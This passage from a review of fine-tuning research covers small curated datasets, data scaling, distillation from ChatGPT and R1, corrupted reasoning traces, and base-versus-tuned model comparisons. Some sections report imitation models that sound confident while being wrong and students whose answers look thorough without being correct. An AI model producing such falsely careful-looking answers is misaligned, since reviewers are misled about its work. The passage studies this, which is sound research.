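Zhao and colleagues ran several checks on whether GPT-4 simply favored long answers. Using another base model, Mistral 7B, they prompted the competing versions to write answers of similar length, and the judges still preferred the one trained on long examples. They also let their best Llama model write longer answers, which made no difference to its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark. Finally, they told people to ignore length and collected 425 preferences between the Llama model trained on the 1,000 longest examples and one trained on all 52,000. People chose the former 71.0% of the time.

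The researchers call these results conclusive evidence against length bias. The checks do make it unlikely that length alone explains the result, but they don't control for other aspects of style. The researchers note that models trained on the longest examples tend to have a more engaging tone, which people could well reward even while trying to ignore length. The human study also compared the long examples with the full Alpaca set, so it can't show that people would prefer them to LIMA's examples.

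In another experiment, which reveals more about the judges, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to criticise each of the 1,000 long answers and then rewrite it with the same content. Their prompt included suggestions to adjust the level of detail, add bullet points or use "comprehensive words". Training on the rewritten answers raised the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 3.16% to 6.00%, although its answers became slightly shorter. If the rewrites kept the same content, presentation accounts for most of that gain.

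The rewriting may also have changed some of the content, since a model that rewrites an answer can also correct it. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the base model averaged 53.1%, the copy trained on LIMA's examples 55.9% and the copy trained on the rewritten answers 56.4%. These modest differences suggest that the choice of demonstrations affects more than style. Zhao and colleagues assume that all the copies had the same knowledge from pretraining and differed in how well they had learned to use it.

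The judges' verdicts therefore don't show that careful curation is necessary. Either the care that went into LIMA's data matters less than its creators thought, or it affects things these judges can't detect, such as whether the answers are true.

The experiment also gives direct evidence that models copy the length of their demonstrations. Training on the longest Alpaca examples instead of the whole set made answers about three times as long with Llama 2 7B, and about twice as long with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. Only the choice of examples differed, so a project that discards short answers can make its model wordier. The effect isn't proportional. LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca ones, but models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length in the main comparison.

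### When more examples keep helping

The small-data claim does worse on tasks with checkable answers. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of increasing size, from 100 examples up to 10,000 where the data allowed. They found that performance roughly followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here *P* is the score in per cent, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. The formula gives an accuracy of about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. In coding, where *b* is 23.43, each doubling multiplies the score by only about 1.03, so stopping early would reduce the score much less.

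The formula summarizes a few measurements and shouldn't be taken too literally. It predicts mathematics accuracy above 100% after about 280,000 examples, so the curve has to flatten somewhere. For multi-step questions, it predicts 28% after 1,000 examples, while the comparison with LIMA's data gives 36%, though that test had only 100 questions. The finding that mathematics accuracy rises with more training data is better supported, because it also held on a separate set of problems designed to detect whether models had seen the test before.

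To find out what the extra examples taught, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples. Mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall as the training set grew. This supports the format claim as far as style is concerned, but it counts against the idea that style is nearly all a model learns. (Errors can slip into demonstrations here too. A sample in the paper's appendix trains the model to say that Shirley Temple was "Chief of Staff", though the answer key has "Chief of Protocol".)

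If 100 examples can set a model's format, a single demonstrator could write them all. At half an hour each, that would take 50 hours, or a little over a week of full-time work. However, every demonstration in this experiment followed the same rigid template, and a model may need more examples to learn a looser style from many different writers.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the knowledge claim, using 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Each event came with a direct question and a multi-step one, which might require naming the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. Training on the events raised accuracy on the new multi-step questions from 27% to 55% for a copy of the model that had first practised multi-step questions about older facts, and from 12% to 37% for a copy that had not.

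So later training can add knowledge, and practice in reasoning seems to help a model use it. The direct questions are less informative, because the researchers also used them to teach the events. The practised copy answered 32 of them correctly even before it was trained on the events, so some answers must have been easy to guess or already learned.

The results refute a stricter hypothesis than the original one. Raghavendra and colleagues take the original to mean that knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining and that a small number of examples can "saturate" performance. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and their corollary was that a small set could "sufficiently tune" a model. A hundred news events add very little to what a model learns in pretraining, and a model can be good enough for conversation while still having a lot to gain in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues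 did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and benefits if developers believe that more examples help.

### Hard mathematics from small datasets

In early 2025 two teams showed that a small dataset could produce large gains in mathematics after all. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000. Each example pairs a hard problem with a long step-by-step solution. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba. Their tests included the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

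| | LIMO | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME before training | 16.5% | 26.7% |
| AIME after training | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| MATH500 before training | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| MATH500 after training | 94.8% | 92.6% |

The same starting model scored ten points higher on AIME in one study than in the other. The exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points, and the teams sampled answers differently. The gains are far larger than this gap, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

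Both teams concluded that the ability was already in the model and that the examples brought it out. The best evidence comes from the solutions used to train s1. A thinking model from Google wrote them, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% to be correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they cared more about the reasoning than the final answer. Since s1 nearly doubled its AIME score after training on so many wrong solutions, it seems to have learned to write out its working, check it and try again, and probably didn't learn mathematics from them.

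In these experiments, a change in style made the answers more accurate, which makes it hard to separate style from capability. When s1 was about to stop reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the stop signal and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and the extra word led it to recount and find three. This method raised the AIME score to 56.7%. Ye and colleagues found that models trained on better solutions wrote longer answers with more words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". Here those words accompany real checking, unlike a hedge that someone adds to look modest.

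When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled several attempts at the same problem, the shorter ones were right more often, perhaps because the model had started with the right approach and didn't need to backtrack.

The results also depend on careful selection. Ye and colleagues filtered their problems from tens of millions of candidates. When they trained the same model on 100,000 less carefully chosen examples, its AIME score fell to 6.5%. Training on a random 1,000 of the 59,000 problems in s1's pool gave 36.7%, well below the 50.0% from the chosen 1,000. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, which isn't clearly different from the chosen set's score. But another model, trained on 800,000 solutions, reached 72.6%, so 1,000 examples hadn't reached the limit of SFT. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match that score.

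A strong starting model matters at least as much. Ye and colleagues trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples, and it got only 10.0% on AIME. They attribute the gap to the newer model's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. That is plausible, but the developer had already fine-tuned both models for chat, and that training may have differed too. According to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), the gain from training on long solutions varies widely between base models. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit, and do better with shorter solutions.

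Neither LIMO nor s1 is a clean test of the original hypothesis, because both started with a model that had already learned to follow instructions. LIMA turned a base model into a chatbot with 1,000 examples. LIMO and s1 used about as many on a model that had already been trained further after pretraining, possibly on mathematics. The number of examples can also be a misleading measure of how much a model is taught, because examples vary in length. LIMO allowed training texts of up to 16,384 tokens, whereas a solution in the school mathematics data may be a few lines long.

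These differences partly reconcile the results from small datasets with the power law. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models on short solutions, and accuracy rose gradually. Accuracy jumped when the 2025 teams used long solutions to fine-tune a strong model, which was much larger than most of those base models and had probably seen a great deal of similar reasoning. The number of examples a model needs seems to depend heavily on what it can already do.

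Even a jump doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. One way to check is to sample the starting model many times on each problem and see whether it ever finds a correct solution. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar test, taking up to 64 answers per problem from the starting model and using the most common one. The starting model still did worse than s1. But the most common answer can be wrong even when several of the 64 are right, so the starting model may have been able to solve more problems than this method suggests.

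## Imitating a stronger chatbot: what transfers and what does not

Instead of using human demonstrators, developers can fine-tune a model on a stronger chatbot's answers to produce an imitation model. Researchers can then give both models the same tests, which helps to show whether SFT copies a demonstrator's style, knowledge or skill. This comparison is harder with human demonstrators because few projects test what their writers know.

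By early 2023 several groups had built models that imitated ChatGPT, and some claimed their models nearly matched it. Vicuna's makers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and concluded that the imitators had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge or ability.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

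Gudibande and colleagues distinguished broad imitation, which means training a model to match a chatbot on everything people ask it, from task-specific imitation, which covers only one kind of task. For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT's answers from the web, using about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 examples from public Discord channels. They trained three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion), on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens.

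The imitation models looked good at first. They stayed on task, while the base models often failed to follow instructions. About 70 crowdworkers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. As in the LIMA study, this figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean people preferred the imitation. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern, though they favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

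Training on more ChatGPT text soon stopped raising the crowdworkers' ratings, and scores on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming stayed flat or fell. Starting from a larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores.

One published example shows how the imitation model's ratings could be so high. ChatGPT and the imitation model both answer a question about how actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. Both answers open with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary. The researchers judged ChatGPT's answer mostly correct and the imitation model's completely inaccurate. For instance, the imitation model's answer describes REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, but the standard version has no critic. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject would probably have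 missed this error.

### Style against knowledge

To measure style, the researchers compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT doesn't answer a prompt the same way twice, so they also compared it with itself to get a rough upper limit:

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
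| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The models picked up the confident tone within the first 20 million tokens, but their use of lists kept moving closer to ChatGPT's after that. The list measure covers only prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, so a model that put a list in every answer would score 100%. The correlation in length is better evidence of close copying, because a model has to learn which prompts ChatGPT answers at length and can't produce the correlation by making every answer longer.

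Knowledge went the other way. Natural Questions is a test of short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. These are the scores after different kinds of training:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. After broad imitation, the larger model scored about half as well as ChatGPT, even though the imitation models sounded just as sure of themselves. The combination is worse for users than an ignorant model that sounds ignorant. (The imitation models also copied some of ChatGPT's caution. They produced less toxic text than LLaMA did, partly because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT does.)

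### Six thousand short questions

Task-specific imitation, shown in the bottom row of the scores, is the exception to the claim in the paper's title. The researchers took ten questions and answers from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. Training on these closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT, and about a third of the gap for the 7B model. So a narrow capability did transfer, with far fewer examples than the broad collection contained.

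The examples may have taught the models to find and state facts they had already learned in pretraining. Six thousand questions can cover only a small part of Wikipedia, so most of the gain probably didn't come from memorising facts that later appeared in the test.

The targeted examples also taught the right format. Answers on Natural Questions get credit for exactly matching a reference answer, and the researchers had asked ChatGPT for answers of a few words. For example, the targeted answer to the question of who plays the medical examiner on *Hawaii Five-O* is "Masi Oka". A model trained on ChatGPT conversations might give the same name in a friendly sentence and get no credit, unless the scoring software extracted the name first. The format of the models' answers could therefore explain some of the fall from 20 to 15 and some of the rise to 27.

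The paper says in one place that the test included three worked examples and in another that it included none. Worked examples would weaken this explanation, because they would show every model the expected format. Gudibande and colleagues themselves attribute the falls to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The main finding doesn't depend on the falls, because broad imitation also failed to improve any of the other benchmarks they measured.

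### The limits of the 2023 result

Gudibande and colleagues listed several things that could change their conclusion. They didn't know what was in ChatGPT's pretraining data, which may have included some of the test questions, and that would exaggerate its lead. They used only supervised training on ChatGPT's answers, although a developer could also use a strong model's judgements for reinforcement learning. They collected their examples in simple ways, mostly by taking what people had posted, and cleverer selection might have worked better.

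The base models were also weak compared with those released over the next two years. The researchers argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning could not make up the difference. They advised developers to improve their base models, and warned that copying a better-informed model may teach a model to guess, as Gao had argued. But they also thought that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another group's manner without paying for its own annotation. Their result is therefore a poor guide to how well a strong base model can imitate a strong teacher.

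### Copying worked solutions

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1, a model that writes out long working before it answers. R1 had learned this largely through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports what happened when the company fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. This kind of training is called distillation, and the written working is called a reasoning trace. DeepSeek used SFT alone, so the students could learn only by copying. Some of the results:

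| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's output | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's output | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's output | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The 32B student came within about seven points of its teacher, R1, on AIME. Even the 1.5B student scored three times as high as GPT-4o. AIME has checkable answers, so the students can't have done well just by sounding like R1.

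The smallest student did much worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Contest mathematics requires ingenuity but few facts, while the science questions also require factual knowledge. This pattern fits a student that has learned to work through problems but lacks the knowledge a larger model can hold.

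The R1 results may therefore extend the 2023 exception more than they overturn the 2023 rule. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning, used stronger base models and tested the students on the kind of problem it had trained them to solve. It didn't show that the students matched R1 on everything people might ask.

R1's output also contains the checking that ordinary demonstrations leave out, including expressions of doubt about a step, repeated calculations and sometimes a revised conclusion. A student model that learns to reproduce such text may end up checking its own work.

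In DeepSeek's report, R1-Zero has the opposite problem to the ChatGPT imitators. It learned by reinforcement learning without any demonstrations and scored 77.9% on the AIME math exam, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares answers to everyday prompts, it won only 24.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model with the same base, won 70.0% of the time despite scoring only 39.2% on AIME.

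### New skill, elicited skill or useful format

The students' gains could have three explanations. They may have learned a new skill and can now solve problems they had no realistic chance of solving before. They may already have had the skill but seldom used it until training elicited it. Or they may have learned a useful format, such as writing out more steps, which gives a model more computation per problem and a written record to check. These explanations overlap, because a useful format may elicit the skill.

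Repeated sampling helps to distinguish a new skill from an elicited one. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts give it a 57% chance of at least one success, but extra attempts don't help if the chance is zero. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took up to 128 answers per problem from models that hadn't yet been trained on long solutions, and used the answer key to pick out a correct one. After training, one answer from a model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before training. Llama 3.1 8B solved fewer than 10% of one set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from the training.

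This favours elicitation. Most of what the trained models could do seems to have been within reach before training, and a model that rarely succeeded had little ability for training to bring out. Still, training brought a real improvement, because the model could now reliably produce a correct answer in one attempt and without an answer key, when before it had succeeded only occasionally.

Training can also require few examples, which supports the same conclusion. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues notably improved a base model's reasoning with fewer than 920 examples, similar to the numbers used for LIMO and s1. Li and colleagues also got much the same accuracy when they used LoRA, a method that in their case updated fewer than 5% of the model's parameters. Earlier work had found LoRA poor at teaching knowledge, so its success here suggests that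 the students didn't need to learn many facts.

The best evidence that imitation can teach a new skill comes from DeepSeek. The company trained a 32B Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached 47.0% on AIME. The version trained on R1's output reached 72.6%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen approaches that the model sometimes tries, so R1's text may have contained methods that the smaller model would rarely have found on its own. But the gap could also mean that the smaller model needed longer training or a better training method. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) offers another possible explanation. A distilled model's wording closely resembled R1's, including connectives and phrases that sound like a person thinking aloud, and this style of reasoning may be more effective.

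### Breaking the solutions on purpose

Li and colleagues tested the format explanation by damaging the training data. They started with 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and made several altered versions. They then fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each version and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
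|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Solutions that all reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Random digits in place of half the digits | 64.2% |
| Random digits in place of all the digits | 2.7% |
| No reasoning words such as "wait" | 63.0% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Final write-up only, without the steps before it | 49.5% |
| Steps from other problems' solutions | 44.5% |

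The student learned nearly as much from solutions with wrong answers or many wrong numbers as from correct ones, but learned nothing useful from solutions whose steps were out of order. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters much more than the content of individual steps. By structure they mean that each step follows from earlier ones, as in a proof. This is much more demanding than using headings and bullet points, which can organize a list of facts whose order doesn't matter.

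Training on the damaged solutions also made the student's answers look careful when they were not. The model trained on shuffled steps wrote longer answers than the one trained on correct solutions and used more words like "wait". More than 92% of its answers began with a phrase such as "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. When the researchers deleted two thirds of the steps from the training solutions, the student used reasoning words 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as much, but its average accuracy fell to 53.5%. A reviewer with only a few minutes might well mistake such an answer for thorough work.

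Longer solutions did help when each step followed logically from the last. The student trained on QwQ's intact solutions wrote about 15,900 tokens per AIME problem and got 40.0% right. Another copy, trained on short solutions from a public dataset, wrote about 690 tokens per problem and got 13.3% right, slightly below the starting model's 16.7%. The two sets of solutions came from different sources, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

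### A weaker teacher with the right manner

If students mainly need a good format, a teacher that isn't especially good at reasoning should be able to supply it. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested this by comparing solutions from R1 with solutions from GPT-4o, which is much weaker at mathematics. They told GPT-4o to imitate the way reasoning models work. It had to restate the problem, explore approaches, check results and draw the findings together, and mark changes of direction with phrases such as "Wait" or "What if". They kept only solutions with correct answers and trained three models on about 18,000 from each teacher. They also tried GPT-4o's solutions with altered, wrong endings, and questions and answers with no working. The scores on MATH500 were:

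| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Answers without working | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o's working with wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o's working with right answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| R1's working with right answers | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The two smaller models did nearly as well with GPT-4o as their teacher as they did with R1, but the larger model gained about half as much from GPT-4o as from R1.

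Some students also outperformed the teacher. With the same instructions, GPT-4o scored 16.7% on AIME (5 of 30 problems), while Qwen scored 46.7% and Ministral 33.3% after training on GPT-4o's solutions. The students can hardly have copied a skill their teacher didn't have, so much of the gain must come from drawing out abilities they already had or from learning a useful format. The researchers had allowed GPT-4o up to five attempts per problem, so the students saw its best work, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. The result needs to be replicated because it is surprising and the test is short.

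The title *Style over Substance* overstates the evidence. Changing the solutions' endings from right to wrong lowered the two smaller models' scores by 14 to 16 points, more than half of their gains. The larger model lost 3.2 points on MATH500 but 20 on the harder AIME problems. Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning, because even the solutions with wrong endings contain correct reasoning up to the answer. They also count real checking and backtracking as style, so their definition includes much that belongs under capability.

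Words like "wait" likely tend to accompany a useful step but aren't what makes it useful. That would explain why the two experiments' results seem to conflict. Lippmann and Yang treated such words as an important part of the style, while Li and colleagues removed them all and lost only 3.3 points. Lippmann and Yang asked GPT-4o for the steps as well as the words, so their experiment can't separate their effects.

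### Copying too much of the teacher

A student model can copy a useful habit without learning when to use it. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compares the length of models' reasoning with how hard people find the same problems. Across 14 models, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning tended to write more on problems that people found harder (a correlation of 0.64). Students trained on their output through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not learn this pattern and mainly copied the length.

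Some of that length is unnecessary. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) shortened the solutions before training student models on them. The students kept up to 96% of the accuracy they got from full solutions, and their accuracy per token was up to 18 times higher. The full solutions still gave the highest accuracy, so the extra text helped somewhat, though perhaps not enough to justify the added length.

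A polished answer can even be worse to learn from. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* compares training small models in mathematics on a stronger model's answers with training them on their own. An AI judge often rated the stronger model's answers higher for quality, but training on them could leave the small model less accurate than training on its own answers. The paper suggests that the stronger model's style is harder for the small model to learn, even when the logic is better. A project that pays demonstrators according to how good their answers look could therefore get worse training data, even if every answer is correct.

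High test scores may also overstate what small students have learned. Yang, Huang and colleagues note in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* that small models fine-tuned on mathematics are brittle when someone alters the input, so part of the gain may come from matching the expected format. Together, these experiments support the view that, at least for students that already had some mathematical ability, the gains come mainly from drawing out that ability through longer, orderly working. Students may also gain new skill, especially when they learn from hundreds of thousands of solutions.

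### Borrowed style and claimed identity

Distillation can also pass on traits that visible style doesn't explain. In a 2026 experiment, researchers separated the model that writes an answer (the producer) from the model it imitates (the target). They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 1,000 prompts from No Robots while imitating one another. Sometimes they named the target, and sometimes they gave the producer three anonymous examples of the target's answers. They removed any explicit mention of a model's identity, then trained three student models on the results in 36 combinations.

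A classifier trained to tell which of the three model families had written a text provided the measure of style. It was right 82.1% of the time on new answers. When a producer imitated a target, the classifier's score for the target rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points. After training on a thousand of the producer's imitations, the students' own writing on neutral prompts moved 10.6 points towards the target.

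The students' claims about their identity did not shift toward the target as their style did. When asked who they were, they named the target's family only 0.3 points more often than students trained on the producer's ordinary answers, a difference well within chance. They named the producer's family 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did. The text apparently still carried signs of the producer after the producer had changed its style.

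This doesn't mean the students usually called themselves by the producer's name. Training on human answers made students much less likely to name the model family they already belonged to, so the comparison with human data may exaggerate how much identity came from the producer. The borrowed style was also only partial, since the classifier still rated the student's writing as closest to the producer's in 35 of the 36 combinations. Most combinations had a single training run. One student, DeepSeek-V3.1, sometimes moved towards the target's identity. The researchers didn't identify the signal that carries identity, which might be a subtler feature of style or something in the content.

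The result matters for projects that collect demonstrations people are supposed to write themselves. A demonstrator might ask a chatbot to write in a plainer or more personal style and paste in the answer. A reviewer would see that style, but a model trained on the text could still pick up the chatbot's other traits.

### What laboratories say about rivals

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic alleges that they did this to extract Claude's capabilities and improve their own models. It also describes distillation as a common and legitimate way for laboratories to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. TechInformed reported that none of the three accused laboratories had yet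 responded publicly.

If Anthropic's account is right, these figures are evidence of an attempt, but they don't measure what the rivals' models learned. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's output, so it could be enough to teach the rivals' models a lot. But most of the exchanges could also have been short or repetitive and taught them little. The content matters too, since Lippmann and Yang's student models gained only a little from answers that didn't show the working.

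Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) describes distillation as a way for Chinese laboratories to improve their models rapidly. The experiments with reasoning traces make that plausible for mathematics and similar tasks. To show that distillation had this effect here, someone would have to train two copies of a rival's model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare them on tasks with checkable answers. A high score from the finished model wouldn't be enough evidence, because a laboratory such as DeepSeek also does its own pretraining and reinforcement learning.

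## Comparing models before and after tuning: how much changes besides style

Test scores and preferences measure only how well a fine-tuned model does. To see which parts of its behaviour are new, researchers can compare a base model with its tuned version, the same model after SFT and sometimes RLHF. Some have compared the two word by word. Others have looked for the smallest change that makes a base model answer like an assistant, or measured how much information such a change contains.

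### Counting the words that change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model answer a prompt, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the prompt and everything the tuned model had written so far, then checked where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. If it ranked first, the two models agreed. They called the position marginal if the token ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower, because the base model would then have been unlikely to choose it.

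Across 1,000 prompts, the base Llama 2 7B model's top-ranked token matched the chat version's token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat version's token was in the base model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens that shifted were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", the "Great" in "Great question", the "Here" in "Here are some", the "1" that starts a numbered list, and the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder. Words that carried facts rarely shifted. For one prompt whose answer was the Chihuahua, the base model ranked that word first, along with most of the details about the dog's weight and length. The models' predictions differed most in the first few tokens and less as the answer went on.

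Not all of these words make an answer sound more confident. "However", "cannot" and "sorry" shifted often too, so tuning had taught the models some caution along with the enthusiasm. Lin and colleagues found much the same words when they compared Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral 7B with its Instruct version. Neither of those tuned models had gone through RLHF, so copying demonstrations seems to be enough to teach the vocabulary. (Vicuna's demonstrations came from ChatGPT, though, which did go through RLHF.)

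The method that produced the 77.7% agreement makes the base and tuned models look more alike than their answers would be. The base model never writes an answer of its own, because after every disagreement the researchers have it continue from the tuned model's text. If the disagreements were spread evenly, the two models would choose the same ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time.

Changing one word can change everything that follows. For example, a tuned model might start its answer about Oxford with "Nobody" where the base model would have started with "King". After "Nobody knows exactly", the base model may well predict most of the same next thirty tokens. The count would then show one shifted token, even though the answer's content is quite different.

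The count can also exaggerate a change, because it treats a switch from "Good question" to "Great question" the same as a switch from 1167 to 1096. Any two competent language models will agree on many tokens, such as the "of" in "University of Oxford", so the 77.7% figure would be easier to interpret if compared with the agreement between two unrelated base models.

The result is better evidence about knowledge than about style. A base model that ranks "Chihuahua" first given the preceding words must have learned the relevant fact in pretraining. But the method can't show that tuning changed only style, because a shifted token's effect on the content depends on what the base model would have written next.

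### Prompting instead of training

If base models need only a little guidance, a prompt might provide it. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, with a general description of a helpful assistant followed by three sample questions and answers. The sample answers open by engaging with the question, give numbered points with details, and close with a friendly summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, and using it doesn't change the model's weights.

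GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Version | Helpful | Factual | Average of six grades | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, simple template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.90 | 162 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 3.18 | 87 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.33 | 200 |
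| Chat version | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.47 | 247 |

With URIAL, the base model closed most of the gap with its tuned version. Stronger base models scored higher than their tuned versions, with Mistral 7B averaging 4.63 against 4.44 and Llama 2 70B averaging 4.74 against 4.67. Mistral's average was almost the same with a different set of three examples, so the choice of topics probably matters little.

The factuality grades rose from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL, although the same model, with the same knowledge, wrote both sets of answers. The orderly format may have helped the model state facts it would otherwise have left out or muddled. Or GPT-4 may have given the answers higher grades because they were tidier, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more.

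Lin and colleagues expect tasks such as coding and mathematics to need further training, not just a prompt. The open models they tested, including those prompted with URIAL, remained weak at both. The researchers also found that tuning can remove knowledge. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral 7B with URIAL gave the new name, while the Instruct version answered that the name had not changed. If SFT can overwrite a fact like this, it affects more than style, though here the effect was harmful.

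In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) asked whether a base model could produce the tuned model's answers, rather than just answers with similar grades. They used 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data. They measured how similar two answers were by dividing the number of distinct word stems that appear in both by the number that appear in either.

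Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to the same open-ended question had an average similarity of 0.34 to each other, since it words things a little differently each time. The researchers took five answers per question from the prompted base model and used the one closest to the chat model's. With their best prompt, the similarity between the two models' answers was 0.33 on the open-ended questions. On the disputed topics it was 0.31, compared with 0.36 between the chat model's own answers.

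The best prompt included a summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to match, which weakens this result. Comparing the best of five attempts with an average also favours the base model. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure too, since "Henry II founded Oxford" and "Henry II never founded Oxford" share nearly all their words. GPT-4 also compared 30 pairs from each set and judged that most of the open-ended pairs matched in both content and format. So the base model can write such an answer when given a rough outline of what to include, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have chosen the same content without one.

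In this study, the base model with the ordinary URIAL prompt scored 4.34 for helpfulness on the open-ended questions, well below the chat model's 4.94. Lin and colleagues had found the base model slightly ahead. The prompts and settings differed, so how much a prompt can help a base model seems to depend on what people ask.

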